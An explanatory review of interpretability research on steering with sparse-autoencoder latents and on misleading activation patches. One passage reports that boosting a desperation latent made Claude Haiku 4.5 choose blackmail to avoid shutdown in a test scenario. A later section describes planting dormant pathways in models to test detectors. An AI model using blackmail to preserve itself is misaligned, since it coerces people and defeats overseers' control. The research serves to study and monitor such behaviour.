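A push of 3 is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the activations it is added to. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured an average residual stream length of about 1,577 in one layer of Qwen3-1.7B and 35 in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Latents also differ in how strongly they normally activate. Many researchers therefore scale the push to the latent's peak activation, which *Many Are My Names* (2026) describes as a conventional heuristic. Others set the latent to a fixed value, as in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), so the push is larger on inputs where the latent was less active.

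A simple way to compare results is to divide the push by the highest activation that the latent reaches on ordinary inputs:

$$\text{relative push} = \frac{\alpha}{a_{\max}}$$

Suppose a latent never exceeds 8 on ordinary inputs, and the output measure depends on its value $v$ as

$$m = 0.1\,v + 2\max(0,\, v - 20).$$

The second term stands for a later component that responds only when $v$ passes 20. The latent starts at 2.

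| | Small push | Large push |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 4 | 40 |
| Relative push | 0.5 | 5 |
| Latent's new value | 6 | 42 |
| Change in the measure | 0.4 | 48 |
| Change per unit of push | 0.1 | 1.2 |

With the large push, 44 of the 48 units come from a component that this latent never activates on ordinary inputs. A researcher who tried only that push would overestimate the latent's ordinary effect per unit by a factor of 12. The small push keeps the latent within its natural range, but its value may still not fit the rest of the input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding a direction can bypass the computation that would normally produce the feature.

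Real models behave somewhat like this example. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) steered latents in four models and compared each effect with a gradient estimate like the one in attribution patching. The estimate was almost exact for very small pushes, and it nearly always had the right sign for pushes scaled to a latent's highest observed activation. At five times that size, the true effect usually differed from the estimate by more than half.

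A larger push can also have less effect than its size suggests. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) steered two Gemma 3 models as they answered multiple-choice questions. They measured pushes in standard deviations of each latent's activation and recorded how much the gap between the logits of the correct answer and the strongest wrong answer changed. When they steered on the question or the answer options, raising the push from 1 to 4 standard deviations increased the average change about 1.6 times, from 0.164 to 0.268. The change grew steadily with the push in 51.8% of latent-prompt pairs.

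Sometimes the kind of effect also changes with the strength of the push. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered a latent in Qwen3-1.7B whose strongest examples were disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. A push of 1,000 removed all the disclaimers. At 500, about a third of the average length of the residual stream, the model instead answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. Testing only one of these strengths would have been misleading about what this latent does.

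The same experiments show that common tests of coherence can miss damaged text. In some conditions, checks for loops and very short outputs found no failures even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level. A study that uses only such checks may therefore report badly degraded text as coherent.

### Detecting a word and producing it

Latents with a clear meaning often work poorly for steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain this by distinguishing input features, which track patterns in the model's input, from output features, which influence its output. They score each latent for both roles, and both scores start from $\ell$, the 20 tokens whose logits the latent's direction raises most, as computed from the model's weights.

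For the input score, they collect 20 to 100 sentences on which the latent fires strongly and take the token in each where it is most active. If $A$ is the set of these tokens, the score is the share of them that also appear in $\ell$:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|A \cap \ell|}{|A|}$$

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and push the latent up by ten times the activation of the most active latent. They then find the token from $\ell$ that the model ranks highest. If that token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, then

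$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

In practice, rank barely affects the output score. In a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, being in tenth place lowers a token's score by only 0.004%, so the output score is close to the probability that the steered model gives to the latent's best token.

Arad and colleagues computed input and output scores for 100 latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Latents rarely scored high on both. In the first half of the layers, they tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores, while in the last third the pattern reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low, perhaps because those latents do intermediate work that neither score measures.

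One latent in layer 8 fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Pushing it moderately did not make its concept appear in the model's output, and pushing it strongly made the model repeat "school". A latent in layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Pushing it by a suitable amount made the model write fluent text about a girl's messy hair.

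The first latent did influence the output, because "school" naturally follows "primary". This suggests that the model uses the latent as a sign of the previous word to predict the next one. This counts as a failure on the output score, which is based on whether the model produces "primary" itself. A low output score therefore shows that a latent does not make the model produce the words associated with it, but later layers may still use the latent.

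Arad and colleagues used the output score to choose latents for steering. Keeping only those scoring above 0.9 raised the number of associated tokens in a 20-token continuation from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4, while discarding latents at random had no significant effect. Some of this improvement follows from how it was measured, since the output score and the token count both use the list $\ell$.

AxBench, an outside benchmark for steering, provides a more independent test. It scores whether the text contains the intended concept, is fluent and follows the instruction. These are the results for two layers of Gemma 2 9B:

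| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, as AxBench first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, as Arad and colleagues reran them | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA (training a small addition to the weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report that selecting latents gave a two- to threefold gain over the results AxBench first reported. Compared with their own rerun, the gain was smaller, at 1.9 times in layer 20 and 1.2 times in layer 31. The choice of latent clearly matters, but asking the model for the concept still works about twice as well.

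### Why selective latents can steer poorly

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to find the best latent for each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text, in a dictionary of 131,072. They scored how well each latent separated texts with the concept from similar texts without it, and how much steering with the latent brought the concept into the model's writing. Latents chosen by human experts scored 98.9 out of 100 for separation and 57.8 for steering. The highest agent scores were 92.9 for separation, close to the experts' score, and 31.5 for steering, about half the experts' score.

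Guo and colleagues use a simple example to explain why activity on ordinary inputs can be a poor guide to a feature's effect on the output. Suppose two activations are always equal on ordinary inputs, and the output equals the second. Regressing the output on the first gives a slope of 1, yet pushing the first alone changes nothing. Because the two never differ on ordinary inputs, those inputs can't show which one the output depends on. Among the latents Guo and colleagues selected by association with the output, a small push typically had only 3–5% of the effect that such a regression predicted.

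A latent can also predict mistakes even when steering it rarely corrects them. Nourbakhsh and colleagues chose latents partly because they predicted wrong answers. Steering these latents on the question or options corrected 0.19% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.06% for random active latents. Latents chosen by another method changed the gap between the answers much more when steered at the end of the prompt, but they did not correct significantly more mistakes.

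### What a latent connects to

Two latents can fire on the same word and promote the same words, yet inhibiting them can affect the network's answer differently. In a May 2026 update from Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two such latents, A and B, that fire on the question "What is the color of grass?". The latents come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts what MLP blocks add to the residual stream. Both respond to green-related text and promote green-related tokens. Inhibiting B changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting A leaves it unchanged.

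Latent A can still affect answers to other questions. Its strongest connections lead to latents involved in writing hexadecimal colour codes. When the network was asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. Latent B connects to latents that name colours in different languages, including one that promotes the word "green". Testing A only on the grass question would have missed its role in writing colour codes.

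To find these connections, Goel and colleagues used a measure from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*. Its starting point is the virtual weight $V_{ij}$, the dot product of the direction that latent $i$ writes to the residual stream and the direction that a later latent $j$ reads from it. With a cross-layer transcoder, the written direction is the sum of what $i$ writes at every layer before $j$ reads. A large virtual weight can be irrelevant, though, because two latents with well-aligned directions may never be active together. Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) therefore adjusts the weight for how often and how strongly they fire together:

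$$\mathrm{TWERA}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i\,a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the two latents' activations, and the fraction is the average activation of $i$, weighted by the activation of $j$. Suppose $i$ has a virtual weight of 5 to one later latent and 0.5 to another. If $i$ is never active together with the first, the TWERA for that connection is 0. If the average activation of $i$, weighted by the activation of the second, is 4, the TWERA for that connection is 0.5 × 4 = 2. In this example, only the connection with the smaller virtual weight operates on ordinary inputs.

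Ameisen and colleagues found that TWERA ranks some connections highly even though their virtual weights are tiny, because the latents fire together so much. TWERA also handles inhibition badly and leaves out effects that travel through attention.

To see whether TWERA helps predict steering, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the model's behaviour on a given prompt when inhibited. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, and scored the position of the correct one as

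$$\frac{\text{rank} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1},$$

so that 0 is perfect and random ordering averages 0.5.

| Information given about each latent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its top connections by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, an improvement from 0.457 to 0.355 would move the correct latent from an average position of 2.8 to 2.4, compared with 3 for random ordering. The connections seem to help, but the effect is modest and ten groups are a small sample. Anthropic asks readers to treat the update like preliminary results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

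The steering in this test is more relevant to ordinary use than adding a direction would be, because it multiplied each latent's existing activation by a negative number and so affected only latents that were already active. It still went further than removing the latents, because it gave them negative values, which they never normally have.

### Crowded directions and split concepts

Latents that need the smallest pushes tend to have many others nearby in the SAE's dictionary. Khan and colleagues measured this crowding as the average cosine similarity between a latent's direction and its 50 nearest neighbours. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation between crowding and the required push was −0.546. It was −0.288 in the same layer of the 2B model and about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B, so crowding is a fairly weak guide in some models. It also predicted only how the latents ranked, not how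 large a push each would need.

Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing one latent also activates its neighbours, which help change the behaviour. But adding a given direction to the residual stream has the same effect on the model whatever other latents the SAE has learned, so crowding itself can't make a latent easier to steer. More likely, neighbouring latents mark a region of the model's activations where several related directions affect refusal. If so, a low $\alpha^*$ may reflect that region more than the latent itself.

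Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, use neighbours to steer more effectively. The usual methods rank latents by how differently they behave on texts with and without the target behaviour, then steer with the top $k$. Liu and colleagues found that steering with more latents did not keep improving the results. When they kept the top 50 latents and drew another 50 at random from the next 100, some of these mixed sets worked better than the top 100.

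Their explanation is that SAEs often split a concept among several latents, some of which rank low even though they would help. Their method adds latents whose directions resemble those of the top-ranked ones, and steers less strongly with the less similar ones. Success rates rose in all 24 comparisons, covering two models, three tasks and four ranking methods, but the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points. The largest was 4.5 points, when steering Llama 2 7B away from toxic text.

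Groups of latents can also have effects that single latents do not. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen latents connected with philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and car-repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three sometimes replaced their content with placeholders. A strict check found placeholders in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers pushed equally hard in random directions. The effect is specific to those latents, but the combined push was more than half the length of the residual stream vector, so the result is weak evidence about how the network handles ordinary text.

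A latent that steers strongly may steer inconsistently. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reviews work in which steering's effect varied with context and sometimes opposed the intended direction. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured consistency by comparing a latent's effect on the logits in each context with its average effect. Crowding and other properties of the latents partly predicted how consistently they steered and how much they disturbed other latents, but the best predictor differed between models.

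### Models that resist steering

A model can sometimes return to its task while it is still being steered away from it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday subjects while steering them toward unrelated ones. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate probabilities while increasing the activation of a latent for body positions. The model began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation.

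Llama 3.3 70B openly restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved on their first attempt in less than 1% of answers. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. These figures leave out any answers in which a model returned to the subject without saying so.

Recovery also depends on the strength of the push. McKenzie and colleagues calibrated the push separately for each latent, so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Recovery was most common slightly below the calibrated strength. Weaker pushes left little to correct, and stronger ones produced repetitive text. When the researchers used one strength for all latents, they saw fewer restarts, because the push was too strong for some and too weak for others.

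The restart seems to be mostly a reaction to the text already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an off-topic beginning, it corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model. After a restart, the steered model stayed on topic better than when it continued an equally long on-topic passage under the same steering, so having relevant text to continue from does not fully explain the recovery.

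McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 latents by comparing unsteered answers paired with the right questions to the same answers paired with the wrong questions. Setting these latents to zero cut the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%. Later parts of a model can therefore counteract steering, and a latent may seem less influential in a long answer than in its first few words. However, the model openly recovered in only 3.8% of answers, so this could explain only a small part of why some latents steer poorly.

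### The cost of a strong push

Steering toward one behaviour often damages others. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, Goodfire's tool that automatically chooses several latents and their strengths for a requested behaviour, such as being funny or concise. They applied it to two Llama models answering 171 academic multiple-choice questions. Another model rated each answer for coherence and for the requested behaviour, both on scales up to 5.

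| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no steering | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, request in the prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama 70B, no steering | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, request in the prompt | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |

Accuracy fell much more for some behaviours. Steering the smaller model to be educational and accessible reduced its accuracy to 24.7%, about what guessing among four options would give. Missing answers counted as wrong, so part of the drop may come from text too incoherent to contain an answer.

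*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) shows that steering more strongly toward a particular type of question made the model's output match that type better but eventually made it less fluent. If a latent changes the target behaviour only at strengths that also make the model much worse at everything else, the steering may be disrupting the network in general rather than revealing the latent's own role.

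### From easy steering to routine use

One can reasonably argue that a network routinely uses a latent if a small push along its direction changes the output. Later layers learned from activations that occurred during training, so they probably learned to respond to that direction because it carried useful information. The argument is strongest when the push stays within the latent's natural range and the prompts resemble those on which it normally fires.

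Even then, the argument leaves out how often the latent fires. Suppose latent E changes the output measure by 0.5 per unit of activation, has a typical activation of 4, and fires on 1 token in 100,000. Its average contribution is $0.5 \times 4 \times 0.00001 = 0.00002$. Latent F has the same typical activation and changes the measure by 0.01 per unit, but it fires on half of all tokens, so its average contribution is 0.02. F therefore contributes 1,000 times as much as E on average, even though steering with E has 50 times the effect per unit of activation.

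A strong push weakens the argument further. Goel and colleagues tested several latents related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part, but pushing up one of the latents made it choose blackmail. This result is a reason to monitor the latent, but not evidence that it shapes the model's ordinary answers.

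Poor steering also doesn't show that the network makes little use of a feature. The "primary" latent may help the model predict the next word every time "primary" appears, even though it scores almost zero as an output feature. A latent that shares its concept with several others may steer weakly because pushing it affects only part of that concept. A latent may also already be having its full effect. In the earlier ablation example, the measure stops rising once the feature reaches 4, so pushing the feature from 6 to 10 would change nothing, although removing it lowers the measure.

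## Pathways that only an intervention switches on

A strong push can take a network outside its normal range and activate a dormant pathway, a part of the network that is silent on ordinary inputs but affects the output when activated. Activation patching can also do this, even though it copies a value that occurred on a real input. Patching a single direction combines part of one input's state with the rest of another's, and the network may never produce that combination by itself. The output can then change exactly as expected, but through a dormant pathway.

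### How patching one direction can activate another

The geometry behind this problem comes from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023). Suppose a state consists of two numbers. The first varies from input to input, but no later layer uses it, so its direction is disconnected. Later layers use the second, but it is zero on every ordinary input, so its direction is dormant.

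Let the state be $h_A = (a, 0)$ on input A and $h_B = (b, 0)$ on input B. Patching from A into B along a direction $v$ of length 1 gives

$$h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v.$$

If $v$ is the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, the patched state is

$$(b, 0) + \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = \Big(\frac{a+b}{2},\ \frac{a-b}{2}\Big).$$

Patching along the diagonal moves the second number by half the difference between the two inputs' first numbers. With $a = 5$ and $b = 1$, the state changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(3, 2)$, and later layers respond to the 2. Patching along either axis alone has no effect, because later layers don't use the first number and the second is the same on both inputs. Copying the whole state gives $(5, 0)$, which also has no effect. Of these patches, only the one along the diagonal changes the output, although the network never uses that direction on ordinary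 inputs.

Setting the diagonal's value to zero on input A also activates the dormant direction, because it turns $(5, 0)$ into $(2.5, -2.5)$. So ablating a learned direction can mislead in the same way as a patch.

Makelov and colleagues also built a network in which the misleading patch produces exactly the expected output. The network turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals $x$. The third number carries the input to the output. Patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5. Patching along the diagonal of the first two numbers instead gives $(3, 2, 1)$ and an output of $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, so the output alone does not distinguish the two patches.

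Such combinations can easily arise in MLP blocks. Each block in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but projects their activations down to 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the activation space have no effect on later computation. When one component passes a feature to another through the residual stream, the MLP blocks in between also receive it, and their neurons' activations vary with it. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect nearly every such block to contain a misleading direction.

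### Learning which direction to patch

An automatic search can find the misleading diagonal, even though nobody would choose it on purpose. The usual search method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about a variable that the network computes, such as which of two names came first in a sentence, and collects pairs of inputs on which that variable differs. For each pair, DAS patches the activation along a candidate direction from one run into the other and measures the probability that the model gives to the answer the hypothesis predicts. Gradient descent then adjusts the direction to raise that probability, while the model's weights stay fixed.

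DAS can also learn several directions at once. To do so, it transforms the state with a learned matrix, swaps some of the new coordinates, and transforms the result back (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*). The standard score is interchange accuracy, the share of new pairs on which the patched model gives the predicted answer.

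The training objective rewards only that answer. It has no term for whether the patched state could occur naturally or whether the unpatched network depends on the direction.

### A misleading direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this problem in GPT-2 Small, using the indirect object identification task, where the correct answer is the name that appears only once in the prompt. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the position of the repeated name, and that name mover heads in later layers read this signal. That work found no significant role for the MLP block in layer 8.

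They used DAS to learn one direction for the position signal in that MLP block's neurons and another in the residual stream just after the block. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| What the patch copied | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
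|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that they do not read | 0% | 13.9% |

In the MLP block, copying just one direction removed almost half of the preference, while copying every neuron slightly strengthened it. Removing the unread part of that direction eliminated most of its effect, as the two-number example predicts. In the residual stream, the learned direction worked almost as well without its unread part. The division into read and unread parts is rougher there, because "read" means only that the name movers read it, and other heads may read the rest.

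Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP block's weights with random numbers and could still find a direction, with a stronger effect than the original. This makes the MLP result even less convincing as evidence about what the model learned.

Makelov and colleagues found the same problem when they patched facts in the larger GPT-2 XL, for example to make it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Patching along the learned directions often worked, but copying the whole MLP state or only the readable part of the direction had a negligible effect. This may explain why ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to one MLP block's output weights, works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. They found that interventions on a single direction could approximate many ROME edits, and that the approximations stopped working without the unread part of the direction.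 An edit can therefore succeed by creating a new pathway instead of changing one that the model already used.

### Whether it is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call this an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept that the geometry will be common, but consider it an ordinary fact about distributed representations. A state varies in many directions across inputs, and there is no reason to expect later layers to use all of them. Even a direction that faithfully represents a variable can therefore have a part that later layers don't use.

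Their main example is the three-number network. Part of the genuine direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, has no effect on the output, because the output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$. Removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along this shorter vector from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction seems to fail the test.

That result depends on the vector's length. The patching formula requires a length of 1, and after rescaling the output is 5, so the genuine direction passes. Rescaling therefore removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues state that it would make it larger. Their broader criticism still holds because the misleading diagonal now passes too. Its readable part also points along $(0, 2, 1)$, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating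 the hidden numbers would swap the roles of the two directions.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from real models. The MLP direction switched GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that a percentage of the preference can be misleading, because a fall in the correct answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing half of the preference. That is true in general, but the average preference in this experiment was about 3.5 logits, so removing 46.7% of it is a substantial change of roughly 1.6 logits. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually contribute to one signal, so three components with effects of this size would be enough to switch the answer.

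The objection to the factual experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so DAS could have learned only to produce that pair's answer. Wu and colleagues suggest training on many facts and testing on others.

The two groups agree on where GPT-2 keeps the position signal. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, interchange accuracy was 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP block. The groups also overlap, since Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The remaining dispute is mostly about how to interpret an effect that appears only under intervention. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as a discovery about the network's latent causal structure. They could well be right, but such a case would still not show that the network uses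 that structure on ordinary inputs.

### Harmless and harmful departures from natural states

A patched state is divergent if it lies outside the range of states that natural inputs produce. Grant and colleagues show that divergence is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Patching enough pairs will produce a divergent state unless the natural states fill a box with sides parallel to the axes.

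They also measured divergence in language models for three common methods: DAS, replacing a state with its SAE reconstruction, and mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between two classes' average states. With all three, the new states were further from natural states than one sample of natural states was from another. This applies even to interventions that change the model's answers as intended.

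Divergence is harmless to many claims if the next layer ignores it. If $Wv = 0$ for the next layer's weights $W$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, and nothing later can respond to $v$. It can also be harmless if later layers depend only on the sign of a number and the patch leaves the sign unchanged. Whether divergence is harmful also depends on the claim. Which pathway produces the effect may not matter if the goal is only to control the model, but it does matter if the goal is to learn how the model normally reaches its answer.

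In one of the harmful examples that Grant and colleagues constructed, a state has four numbers, $h_1$ to $h_4$, and three units read them:

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$

$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of the units is positive. Class A inputs have the state $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ or $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, and class B inputs have $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ or $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. The difference between the class averages is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. The researcher adds this difference to each B state to turn it into an A state.

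| State | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: $(0, 1, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: either state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ after the patch | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B: $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ after the patch | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed. On $(0, 0, 1, 1)$, the patch works through $u_1$, which natural A inputs also use. On $(0, 0, 1, 0)$, it works entirely through $u_3$, which is inactive on every natural input. Moving that patched state to the closest mixture of natural A states removes the effect. We can't tell from the 100% success rate that half of the successes depend on a dormant pathway.

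An activated pathway can also affect behaviour that the experimenter did not test. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, and a number representing the context to the example. The patch still produced A in some contexts, but in others it produced C, which the unpatched network would not have produced there.

As a partial remedy, they added a penalty to DAS training for distance between the patched state and the average of natural states with the intended variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. But the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and they had no general way to tell which kind a given patch had caused.

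### Planting pathways to test the detectors

In a real network, nobody knows which successful patches used the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) avoided this problem by adding dormant pathways to four pretrained models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks were subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

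Each planted unit reads the input $\tilde{x}$ of a later MLP block along a direction $u$:

$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(u^\top \tilde{x} - b\big)$$

Liu and Chen set the threshold $b$ slightly above the highest value that $u^\top \tilde{x}$ reached on any test prompt. The unit is therefore inactive on all of those prompts and does not change the model's answers. If an intervention pushes $u^\top \tilde{x}$ past the threshold, the unit fires and usually changes the preference between the two answers.

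The pathways were of four kinds. The first used new units, the second drove one existing neuron, and the third spread the same drive over 64 neurons. The fourth, which was the hardest to detect, spread it over 128 neurons and kept each one within its natural range, so only the combination of their values was unusual.

Running every intervention again with the planted pathways switched off shows which successes depended on them. If an intervention changed the answer as intended, but the answer changed back without the pathways, the success came from the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen tested 1,405,500 interventions, including full patches, mean-difference patches of various strengths and several forms of DAS.

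The distance between the patched state and natural states did not work as a warning sign that a patch had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. They tested the distance to the nearest natural state and the distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural states. Both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task in every model, and neither scored above 0.62 on either task.

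Scores below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism successes were closer to natural states than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, normal-looking change switch the answer, while genuine successes often need a larger change. If so, choosing the patch closest to natural states could favour the wrong mechanism.

### Clamping later neurons to their natural range

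Their alternative looks at what happens after the patch. For each later MLP neuron, Liu and Chen recorded the range of values on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeated the intervention while forcing every neuron to stay in its range, one layer after another. If $m$ is the difference between the two answers' logits, the score is

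$$\frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(m)\,(m - m_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median of } |m| \text{ on natural prompts}}.$$

Suppose a patch produces $m = 4$, clamping lowers it to 1, and the median is 3. The score is then $(4 - 1)/3 = 1$, so activity outside the natural range contributed as much to the decision as a typical natural preference. Divergence that has no effect on later layers scores zero, because clamping it leaves $m$ unchanged.

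The table gives the lowest and highest average detection scores across the four models and two tasks. "Local distance" is the distance to the surface fitted through nearby natural states. "Projection" moves each later layer's activations toward nearby natural combinations, then clamps them.

| Planted pathway | Local distance | Clamping | Projection and clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| New silent units | 0.21–0.60 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
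| One existing neuron | 0.26–0.59 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| 64 existing neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| 128 neurons, each in range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores in the upper three rows are less impressive than they look, because Liu and Chen designed those pathways to push individual neurons out of range. The new silent units have a natural range of zero, so clamping them nearly repeats the operation that defines the right answer. Liu and Chen therefore treat these rows as checks that the method works at all.

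The bottom row is the most important test because it covers cases where each neuron's value is normal but the combination is not. Suppose two neurons each range from 0 to 10, but their sum is always 10 on natural inputs. If both are at 9, clamping each to its range changes nothing, even though that combination never occurs naturally. Projection can detect some such cases. It scored 0.73–0.85 for both Pythia models and for agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, but only 0.57 for pronouns in GPT-2 and 0.48 for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B. None of the detectors tested was reliably better than guessing in that last case, so the problem remains unsolved.

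### DAS finds the shortcuts

DAS tends to find a planted pathway if one is available. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen trained DAS on models that contained one of the three more visible kinds. The planted pathway supplied more than half of the preference for the new answer in 81–100% of DAS's successes, depending on the model and the kind of pathway. On the agreement task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but between 47% and 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Because the planted pathways were strong by design, these figures describe how DAS behaves when a strong pathway is present and don't measure how often networks have one.

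They also prevented DAS from using the 32 main directions of variation in the state and the direction it had found in the unmodified model. On the pronoun task, DAS still succeeded on 8–26% of examples, mostly through planted pathways.

Penalizing unnatural activity in later layers helped in GPT-2. When unrestricted DAS was applied to pronouns, the penalty reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on visible planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When DAS could not use the genuine directions, the penalty lowered its success rate, but at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied mainly on the planted pathways. A search that cannot reach the real mechanism may therefore find a false one even with the penalty.

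### How often it happens in unmodified models

In models without planted pathways, the clamping test found almost nothing. For standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task had a clamping score above 1. In Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS excluded one main direction and the direction DAS had found before. It succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, and none of those successes scored above 1. Liu and Chen think the model's genuine signal probably extends beyond a few directions, so DAS could still find some of it.

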